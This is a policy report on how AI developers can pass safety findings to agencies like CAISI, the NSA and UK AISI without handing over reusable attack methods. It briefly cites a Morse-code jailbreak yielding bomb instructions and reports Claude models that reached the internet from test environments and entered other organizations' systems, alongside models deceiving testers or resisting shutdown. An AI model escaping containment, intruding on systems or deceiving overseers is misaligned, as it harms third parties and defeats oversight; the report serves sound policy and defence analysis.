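# Sharing conclusions about AI risks without sharing reusable attack methods

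## What a safety finding contains and which agencies receive it

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon, and for tendencies to act against their developers' wishes. Outside researchers and government bodies run similar tests. A safety finding is a result from one of these tests, together with the evidence for it. Governments want these findings because some of them bear on national security. In the United States and Britain, developers share findings, or the models themselves, largely through voluntary arrangements. Sharing findings is difficult because the details that prove a danger can often be used to cause it.

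For example, the US company Anthropic at first withheld from general release its model Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, could use it, though Anthropic had added another 150 organizations by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Suppose an official at a security agency (a government body with intelligence, military or cyber-defence duties, such as the US National Security Agency, the NSA) asks whether this much caution is justified. Anthropic could reply with a risk rating, but the official would have to take it on trust. It could instead hand over a working exploit, meaning code that turns a software flaw into an attack. The exploit would settle the question, but it would also give the agency, and anyone who later steals the file, an attack that works until someone repairs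 the software.

### The parts of a finding

A safety finding has up to four parts. The first is a claim, for instance that a model can break into a company's network without human help. The second is the evidence for that claim, such as scores, success rates, logs and transcripts of what the model did. The third is elicitation, the work of drawing the ability out, which includes the prompts, the tools, any extra training and the effort the testers spent. Many findings also include a fourth part, a product that works on its own, such as an exploit or a set of prompts that defeats a model's refusals. In this report, "attack method" means any part of a finding that someone could reuse to cause harm. It is usually the product or the elicitation recipe, but it can be any of the four.

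Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, gave an early inventory of what can go wrong when people share such material. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the warning came from inside the companies that do the testing. They named four kinds of potentially hazardous information:

- Results, because news that a new offensive technology works could draw investment into weapons or cyber-attack programmes.
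- Test datasets, because someone else could train a model on them.
- Elicitation techniques, because a bad actor could apply them to similar models. The authors urged most caution where a technique had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find.
- Models that testers have deliberately trained to be dangerous, which in the more inventive cases they compared to "gain-of-function" research in virology, where scientists make a pathogen more potent in order to study it.

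The entry for results is the awkward one because it means that a claim can do harm even with every technical detail removed. Shevlane and colleagues supported it with a remark that in the 1940s the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that one could be built.

Two years later, in *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew a more convenient line between what to share and what to withhold. They set out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. They wrote that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may find it in its own interest to tell others, so that they can reduce the risk. Methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to merely testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". On this view, the discoverer can share the conclusion but should withhold the method.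 This is a sensible default, but Song and colleagues gave it two sentences and no evidence, and the bomb analogy is one historical remark. Neither group measured how much a conclusion alone helps an attacker.

### Five kinds of finding

How well the parts come apart depends on what the testers found.

When a model discovers a flaw in someone's software, testers show that the flaw matters by exploiting it. The best proof is therefore the exploit itself, which attackers could also use. Once the maker repairs the program and users install the repair, the exploit loses most of its value.

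Developers are responsible for fixing weaknesses in a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The method for bypassing these safeguards may take only a sentence to describe. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after the system's release. Stating that finding reveals the method. A developer could say only that "an encoding trick defeats the refusals", but readers would then have a short list of encodings to try. Other bypasses are long and intricate, so a summary of them reveals much less.

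No equivalent of a software patch exists when a model can help with dangerous chemical or biological tasks. The developer can block the model's answers, but a correct answer stays dangerous once written down, because the chemistry doesn't change. Researchers can still share their conclusion fairly easily without the dangerous details. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the researchers report the difference in how well they did. They need to guard the test material, because a bank of hard questions with correct answers is the kind of dataset that Shevlane and colleagues feared someone would train on.

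Findings about misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving testers or resisting shutdown, usually give outsiders the least information to misuse. A criminal gains little from learning that a model lied. Capability results can also alert competitors to coming products, so Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers rely on alignment results when they report to one another. Developers would promptly share unexpected or important problems, describe the model's training only in outline, and add detail when a class of training methods is causing the trouble. In some incidents of 2026, however, the misbehaviour was itself a break-in. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta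 and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. A log that documents a model's break-in may also contain enough detail for someone to repeat it.

Sometimes an elicitation technique is itself the finding. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as an ability the research community had missed. Such a technique is not specific to one program or model. It may make many similar systems more capable, for attackers as much as for testers, and no vendor can patch it. An agency badly needs the technique because it shows what a determined user could get out of a model that looks harmless under casual testing.

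### Three levels of detail

A developer can share a safety finding with an agency at three levels of detail. An aggregate judgment is a conclusion without its method, such as a score, a risk level or a statement that the model crossed a threshold. A redacted report is a full report with hazardous or confidential passages removed. Full technical detail is everything another team would need to reproduce the finding, including prompts, code, transcripts and test material.

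In an invented example, an AI developer called Orrin Labs tests its model, Tarn, on a sealed network. Tarn finds an unknown flaw in Ledgerpost, a file-transfer program that hospitals and water utilities run, and writes an exploit that lets an outsider take over a server without a password. Tarn succeeds in seven of ten attempts after two security engineers spend three weeks building tools and refining prompts. With an ordinary prompt and no special tools, it fails in all ten attempts.

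The aggregate judgment that Orrin Labs might send reads, in full: "Tarn can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used server software without human help. We rate its cyber capability as High, one level above our limit for general release." The other two versions are longer, and the table lists what all three contain.

| Item | Aggregate judgment | Redacted report | Full technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
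| Risk rating | Included | Included, with the reasoning | Included, with the reasoning and internal drafts |
| Success rates | Absent | Seven in ten with special tools, none in ten without | The same, with logs of all twenty attempts |
| Preparation | Absent | "Two engineers, three weeks" | Work records and discarded approaches |
| Affected software | "Widely used server software" | "A file-transfer program common in hospitals and utilities" | Ledgerpost, with version numbers |
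| The flaw | Absent | General type and severity | Exact place in the code and the input that triggers it |
| Prompts and tools | Absent | One paragraph of description | Complete, ready to run |
| Transcripts | Absent | Short extracts with the commands blacked out | Complete |
| Exploit | Absent | A statement of what it achieves | Working code |
| Test network | Absent | A summary | A copy that others can run |

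The aggregate judgment is true, since Tarn did work without human help during the attempts, but it misleads readers by leaving out the three weeks that came before. Much of what a threat analyst wants to know is whether the danger comes from any customer with a password or only from a skilled team with time to spare, and that information first appears in the redacted report.

Different readers also need different parts of a finding. The maker of Ledgerpost needs to know where the flaw is and what triggers it, but doesn't need Tarn's prompts. An analyst assessing Tarn needs the success rates, the preparation and perhaps the prompts, but could do without Ledgerpost's name. A hospital needs that name and some advice on what to switch off. A redaction that suits one of these readers can leave another with nothing useful, so deciding how much detail to share partly means deciding which details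 to share with whom.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed something close to the aggregate judgment in 2023. They suggested that developers could tell one another when a model passes certain danger thresholds, set those thresholds high to avoid sharing granular information, and withhold the rest until deployment. Their concern was that a company that learns it has fallen behind its rivals may hurry and spend less on safety. That concern has little relevance to a government agency, which builds no competing product, so the case for telling an agency only that a model has passed a threshold has to rest on misuse, leaks and trade secrets.

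### The channels to government

In the United States, the older channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

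Developers mostly use this channel to share the model itself, and the government then makes its own findings. They frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what a model can do. CAISI is a civilian body within the Commerce Department, but evaluators from across government may join its tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-convened group of national-security specialists from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

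On June 2, 2026, President Trump created another channel with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order deals with cyber capabilities, and three of its provisions are relevant here.

The order calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so here it may be the developer who receives a conclusion without its method. Secrecy also helps keep the scores meaningful, because developers can train on leaked test questions, by accident or on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended keeping some tests private for this reason.

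A voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first limited release, which may come well before the public one. An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not spell them out. It also bars reading its section on the framework as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

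The remaining provision creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, discover and validate them, and help distribute patches. To validate a finding like the Ledgerpost flaw, the clearinghouse will need nearly full technical detail, because nobody can confirm such a flaw from a risk rating.

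The order does not require developers to share their own findings or their elicitation methods. But the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points).

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to set up four layers of control: internal monitoring of capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The teams and the auditors report to that committee. In the long extracts published in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), no government body receives anything. Duball's *White House, major AI developers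 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the officials also announced no means of enforcement.

The commitments that followed in December do not include a report to an agency. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. However, the companies agreed on these dates with the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that is the government's main forum for AI safety and whose chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The published commitments do not cover what companies tell the task force in meetings.

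Britain's channel for safety findings is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department. Developers voluntarily give it access to models, often before release, and it runs its own tests. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. As in the United States, this links a civilian testing body to an organization that both defends networks and spies on them.

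### Two opposite worries

The NSA protects American systems and also collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into other people's computers. These duties conflict over the Ledgerpost flaw. To protect hospitals, the NSA has to tell the program's maker about the flaw, but once the maker fixes it, the NSA can no longer use it against foreign servers that run the program. An agency with both duties may be tempted to withhold from the maker a finding that a developer shared for defence.

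The US arrangements do little to reduce this worry. The Congressional Research Service describes the review window as time for agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications. A commentator at Semafor argued that its real use is to give the government a head start, which could help offensive cyber operations as well as defence. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The NSA already uses Claude Mythos. These facts are evidence of access and motive, but they do not establish that any agency has used a developer's safety finding to mount an operation.

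The terms that might prevent it are hard to examine. Any limits on what agencies may do with a model would belong in the voluntary framework, and the White House told Semafor that it did not plan to publish the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the President to release it. Theft is another risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems become a target when they gather sensitive model details and threat data in one place.

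The opposite worry is that an agency without details cannot judge the threat. It cannot distinguish a model that any criminal could misuse from one that takes two engineers three weeks to misuse. It also does not know which servers to protect and cannot detect errors in the developer's tests. An agency with access to the model can run its own tests, but repeating Orrin Labs' preparation from scratch would take 21 of the 30 days, even if the agency's engineers were as good as Orrin's and guessed the right approach at the start.

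Missing detail is most harmful when a finding is reassuring. One successful break-in proves that a model is capable of it, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Song and colleagues concede that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". If Orrin Labs had tested Tarn only with the ordinary prompt, it would have reported in good faith that Tarn could not exploit unknown flaws. An agency that received only that conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

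## Aggregate judgments of what a model can do

Aggregate judgments are the easiest thing for a developer to share and the hardest for an agency to check. They vary in how much of the finding they leave out. "Tarn succeeded in seven attempts out of ten" omits the method. "Tarn's cyber capability is High" also omits the number of attempts and successes, and "Tarn is above our limit" omits the capability level too.

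### From test runs to a threshold

In testing, a model attempts a task, and a grader (a person or a program) marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The mark doesn't show how an attempt failed. Tarn scored zero out of ten with an ordinary prompt, but it would have received the same score whether it refused to try, never looked in the right file, or found the flaw every time and then wrote an exploit that crashed. A refusal shows little about ability, because someone who defeats the safeguards may get a different result. A crashed exploit suggests that Tarn is close to succeeding.

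The testers then convert the marks into a success rate, but ten attempts give only an imprecise estimate. If Tarn's true success rate with an ordinary prompt were 26%, it would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of twenty. Its seven successes with special tools give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 93%. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations gain statistical validity when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether the evaluators did this.

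Averaging over many tasks hides which tasks the model solved. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the evaluators also judged that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. An analyst who saw only the exploit score might have concluded that the model was harmless. The judgment about enterprise systems corrects that, and it is useful mainly because it specifies which systems are at risk and what access the model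 needs.

Comparing models across different tests requires a common scale. CAISI has rated US and Chinese models on a scale based on Elo, the chess rating system, in a time series that starts in early 2025. The trend lines for both countries are rising. Elo ratings are relative, since they predict how often one player will beat another. They therefore show which model is ahead, but not whether any of the models could shut down a hospital.

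A threshold reduces the scale to a yes or a no. A model that barely misses it looks the same as one that is nowhere near, and the reader can't see how the line was chosen. The US government's label "covered frontier model" is one such judgment. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy commentary by Rosen and O'Brien, points out that Executive Order 14409 does not clarify what factors will decide whether a model gets the label, or how much of the reasoning will become public.

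### Warning, priorities and defence

How much these losses matter depends on what the agency wants to do.

An aggregate judgment can be enough for someone who wants to warn people and needs to know that a danger exists and roughly who could use it. US terrorism alerts offer a rough comparison. The lower grade, an Elevated Alert, covers a credible threat that is general in timing and target. The higher grade, an Imminent Alert, requires a threat that is credible, specific and impending. Orrin Labs' statement that Tarn can exploit "widely used server software" would support something like an Elevated Alert, but could not support an Imminent Alert.

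Setting priorities takes more information, because the agency has to rank this model against others and decide where to send a limited number of analysts. It can do that only if the developers tested in comparable ways. One company's "High" may be another's "Medium", and a model that looks weaker may have been tested less thoroughly. The agency also wants to know how long access to a dangerous capability will stay limited. Orrin Labs can cut off a criminal as long as only its customers can use Tarn, but if a freely downloadable model will match Tarn in six months, the agency has that long to get hospitals ready.

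For defence, an aggregate judgment is close to useless, because it does not name the software to patch or switch off.

### The rules intelligence agencies already follow

Intelligence agencies routinely share conclusions without revealing the methods behind them, and the United States has written rules for doing so. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issues these rules as numbered directives. The directives don't apply to AI companies, but an NSA analyst who bases an assessment on an AI developer's rating must follow them.

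Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality, including completeness, age, possible deception, and the source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias. Several of these factors apply to a company reporting on its own product. Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgments.

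The directive distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgment is. An analyst may not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. The analyst must express likelihood using a fixed set of terms: "almost no chance" (1 to 5%), "very unlikely" (5 to 20%), "unlikely" (20 to 45%), "roughly even chance" (45 to 55%), "likely" (55 to 80%), "very likely" (80 to 95%) and "almost certain" (95 to 99%). Orrin Labs' "High" is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level, so an analyst would have to find out what it is based on before repeating it.

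These rules came partly from the failure of the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which stated levels of confidence without explaining them. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to require in 2004 that someone check whether intelligence products express their uncertainty properly. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007 and told analysts to explain the basis for their confidence. An unexplained risk rating from an AI developer has the same defect as the 2002 estimate.

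Analysts can't always explain the basis for a judgment to every reader, since doing so may expose a spy or an intercepted line. ODNI's Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, addresses this problem with tearlines, which are portions of a report that give the substance of a more secret version without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational information. A tearline must stay consistent with the original. For certain unevaluated threats inside the United States, it must also label the source "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for thinking so, or "undetermined" if it does not. Writers must add as much context about credibility as they can without exposing the source.

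A developer's aggregate judgment is less like a tearline than it seems, because readers trust a tearline partly on the basis of the full report behind it. That report exists inside the government, and cleared people can compare the two. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) says sourcing in analytic products should let readers find and retrieve the originals. An agency that finds a tearline not detailed enough can ask for a better one and propose the wording. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. It must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency and, if the agencies can't settle it, to the Director of National Intelligence. If the originating agency later changes its assessment of the source, it has to tell everyone who received the tearline.

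No published rule gives an agency these protections when it deals with an AI developer. When Orrin Labs sends its two sentences, it keeps the full report, and the agency can't compare the two versions or appeal if the company refuses to say more. The deadlines, the duty to correct and the right of appeal are therefore more worth copying from the tearline system than the short format is.

### What "found" and "not found" are worth

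A calculation shows how much an agency loses when it receives a conclusion without the method. Suppose that before any testing, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do some dangerous thing, and that the tests wrongly report the ability in 5% of the models that lack it. The calculation also needs the detection rate, which is how often the tests find the ability in a model that has it. The detection rate depends on elicitation, which an aggregate judgment leaves out.

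Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability. Thorough testers, with a detection rate of 90%, would find it in 270 of them and miss it in 30. They would also wrongly flag 35 of the 700 models without it and clear the other 665. So 270 of the 305 models reported as "found" (89%) would have the ability, as would 30 of the 695 reported as "not found" (4%).

Hasty testers, with a detection rate of 40%, correctly find the ability in 120 models and miss it in 180. They report "found" for 155 models, 120 of which (77%) have the ability, and "not found" for 845, 180 of which (21%) have it.

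The same arithmetic as a formula, with *p* for the prior, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

- after "found": *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)
- after "not found": *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

An analyst who has only the conclusion doesn't know which testers produced it. If the two kinds of testers seem equally likely, the effective detection rate is 65%, which gives the bottom row of the table. The words in brackets are ODNI's terms for each probability.

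| Detection rate | After "found" | After "not found" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% (very likely) | 4% (almost no chance) |
| 40% | 77% (likely) | 21% (unlikely) |
| Unknown, either equally plausible | 85% (very likely) | 14% (very unlikely) |

After "found", the agency should act whether the testers were hasty or thorough, since the probability of danger is well above one half in both cases. After "not found", the remaining risk is five times as high with hasty testers as with thorough ones. An agency that prepares for any danger above 10% would therefore prepare if the testers were hasty but not if they were thorough. With these numbers, withholding the method weakens a report of "not found" much more than a report of "found". Testers would need a detection rate of about 88% before "not found" justified saying "almost no chance".

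The inputs are invented, and two of them matter a good deal. If the model is the successor to one that already had the ability, a prior of 70% would be more reasonable than 30%. A "not found" result from hasty testers then lowers the probability only to 60%, so the analyst should still think the model is probably dangerous.

The opposite conclusion, that the model does have the dangerous capability, depends on the false-positive rate. If that rate is 20% rather than 5%, a report of "found" means only a 66% chance that the danger is real with thorough testers, and 46% with hasty ones. An agency therefore also needs some evidence that false alarms are rare. This evidence is easier to supply, because a single success that someone independent has watched or repeated rules out most false alarms, while checking a failure to find something requires examining the search or repeating it.

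### How much effort changes the result

It is mostly unknown whether real tests are closer to 90% or to 40%. The best recent evidence comes from UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the Anthropic model described above. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model did better when it could use more computing during an attempt. The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. A team with a smaller budget could have run its tests correctly and still reported weaker performance.

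The result covers one model and one kind of effort, computing, which anyone with money can buy. It gives no detection rate and leaves open how much extra training or better prompts and tools would add. But it shows that a "not found" means little unless the reader knows the testers' budget. It also suggests that such findings become outdated, because as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford effort that the testers could not. The age of a negative finding therefore deserves the attention that Directive 203 gives to the age of any source.

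Time is another limit. Theo Bearman, a researcher whose comments appear in the piece by Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators working with AI companies have had trouble reaching conclusive assessments in the time available. He wants access to last longer than the order's 30 days.

Results from the same tests could cause a false alarm. UK AISI's practice networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the model's success there may not carry over to well-defended systems. A reader who took "can attack company networks" to include a well-guarded bank could be wrong, and only a description of the practice network would prevent that mistake.

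Developers could fix much of this without giving away an attack method. If Orrin Labs had tested Tarn only with the ordinary prompt, it could have written: "We found no such ability. We allowed five million tokens per attempt. When we ran the same tests on an older model that we know has the ability, they detected it 40% of the time." An attacker would learn very little from this, but the agency could use the second row of the table. The agency would still have to trust the 40% figure, and the ability may be easier to detect in an older model than in a new one. But if the figure were false, an auditor could later disprove it, which would be hard to do with a rating of "High".

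### Two proposals for what to pass on

In June 2024, researchers proposed a scheme that would have made reports of dangerous model abilities routine. They developed the scheme, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (abilities that can serve attack or defence), through interviews with 66 experts. It borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws. Whoever finds the ability reports it to a coordinator, ideally a US government office, which sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for that kind of threat. The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 works similarly, but it handles software flaws, while the 2024 coordinator would have handled model abilities.

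The proposal includes a tentative list of fields for each report:

- the developer or evaluator, and the model's identity
- how sensitive the information is
- a full accounting of the tests for dual-use capabilities and their results, with the size and scope of the testing and who took part
- current and planned safeguards, with plans for responding to an incident
- the computing used for training, including the time, the chips and the location.

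It would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the techniques used to train and fine-tune it (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model). It would omit these details because they are commercially sensitive and thieves might want them to build competing systems.

The third field is the valuable one because "size and scope" is roughly what an analyst needs to estimate the detection rate. The exclusions fit less well because they are based on whether information is a trade secret, not whether it is dangerous. The list doesn't specify whether a report should include the prompts used to draw out an ability, though those may be the most reusable part of the finding. If the testers used fine-tuning instead, the agency might never learn how they did it. The proposal leaves the level of detail to a later standard-setting process.

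The reporting scheme's designers wanted penalties for inaccurate reporting and some means of verification, so that the government would not have to take reports on trust. In their example, a company reports that a model can attack critical infrastructure, and CISA repeats the evaluation before it alerts the National Security Council. They estimated that the coordinating office would need 15 people and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, that is $8,000 each, which is enough to sort and forward them but hardly enough to test the models again. Other agencies would therefore have to do the checking from their own budgets.

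*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a framework for what the two best-informed members of the international network of AI safety institutes should share with the rest. Under this framework, the two institutes share information by default if it is not proprietary and a leak could not advance AI capabilities or raise national-security risks. If the information might be proprietary or a leak could have either effect, they withhold it from the network, though they might still tell a trusted ally privately. They decide unclear cases individually.

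Thurnherr calls the resulting categories "No Brainers", the "Gray Area", and "High Trust" information. The No Brainers are standards for evaluation and risk management, software for testing, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. The Gray Area covers risk estimates, capability forecasts, test results on released models, and detailed evaluation methods, including elicitation. High Trust information includes results on unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and trade secrets such as model weights.

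The first category contains no test results. Thurnherr shares the worry of Shevlane and colleagues that results can steer hostile actors towards new research, and adds that developers may stop cooperating if an institute shares too freely. The same result is High Trust before a model's release and in the Gray Area afterwards. The middle of the framework is too coarse, because a one-line score and a complete elicitation recipe can end up in the same category, and Thurnherr accepts that the categories need splitting. The framework also addresses a network of many countries, so it doesn't settle what one domestic agency should receive.

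The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has since published agreed practices for automated testing, which are clearly "No Brainer" material. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes them.

### What Britain publishes and what Washington stopped publishing

UK AISI goes further than Thurnherr's default by publicly releasing conclusions about named models. In July 2026 it published its first public analysis of how far the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) trail the best closed ones in cyber capability. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the gap had shrunk during the year. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were contenders for best open-weight model when they were released. It tested specific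 skills with narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, and used "cyber ranges", simulated networks with built-in weaknesses, to test whether a model could plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

An agency can use this aggregate judgment without seeing any prompts or exploits. If the gap is closing, restricting access to a closed model gains less time than it used to. Separating skills from whole attacks also shows a difference that a single score would hide. The analysis was not meant to help a particular hospital and would not do so.

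CAISI used to publish assessments as well. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the account. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies.

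If that concern was the motive, officials were treating conclusions themselves as sensitive, not only the methods behind them. But Gizmodo's account mentions no published report that had helped an attacker, and a turf fight could also explain the pause. Some officials thought that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The pause also followed other setbacks for CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements without explanation.

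Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 30 to ask that CAISI resume publishing "to the extent possible". He argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In an August 13 letter posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports. He complained in particular that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although CAISI was supposed to study both and publish "as appropriate" under the administration's own AI plan.

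Khanna's letter also quotes from the Kimi K3 assessment, which CAISI published with UK AISI in July, after the reported halt, so the halt was not total. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the center had "stopped publishing its research" and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim about publishing is too broad, because NIST's website has more recent work from the center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This work includes an item on GLM-5.3 (released by the Chinese company Z.ai in August), a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

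The later items are about methods or Chinese models. Full public assessments of new American models seem to have stopped, but the assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, included the leading US models' results on the same 41 tasks for comparison. Readers could therefore learn from it whether American models can write working exploits.

The White House has also kept to its plan not to publish the testing framework. It finished the document in August and had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A hospital told that a model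 is "covered" can't look up what the model had to do to receive that label.

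## Redacted reports and who checks the redactions

A redacted report includes much of what a bare rating leaves out, such as the reasoning, the success rates and the effort behind them. Readers have to trust whoever removed the rest, which for AI models is usually the developer whose product the report describes.

### How a passage gets removed

The developer's staff write a complete version for internal use, then mark what outsiders should not see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing or training. A third reason is to protect the developer's own defences. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a public account of how a company guards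 against its own staff could guide a malicious insider.

Something must then replace the marked passage. In the invented Orrin Labs report, a phrase replaced Ledgerpost's name and one paragraph replaced the prompts and tools. Delaney and colleagues would instead divide the material by subject, putting evidence about AI misbehaviour in a part suitable for public summary and evidence about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. Besides security procedures, the annex would cover the model's scores on dangerous biological, chemical and cyber tasks and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards), because both determine how much harm an insider could do with the model.

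If an outside reviewer reads the original report and writes a review, the developer may redact both documents before the public sees them. Redacting the review can do more damage than redacting the report, because the review contains an outsider's reasons for believing or doubting the redacted report.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

To redact well, a developer has to know what its readers need. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It concerns the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can still earn a good mark if the developer describes it fully. The checklist has six parts:

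- Threat relevance: the threat that the test bears on, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with the model's response.
- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, how the testers set the grading criteria, and how far the graders agreed.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used, "in sufficient detail".
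- Performance: typical and best scores, the margin of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test and how the testers recruited them, or another comparison if a human one makes no sense.
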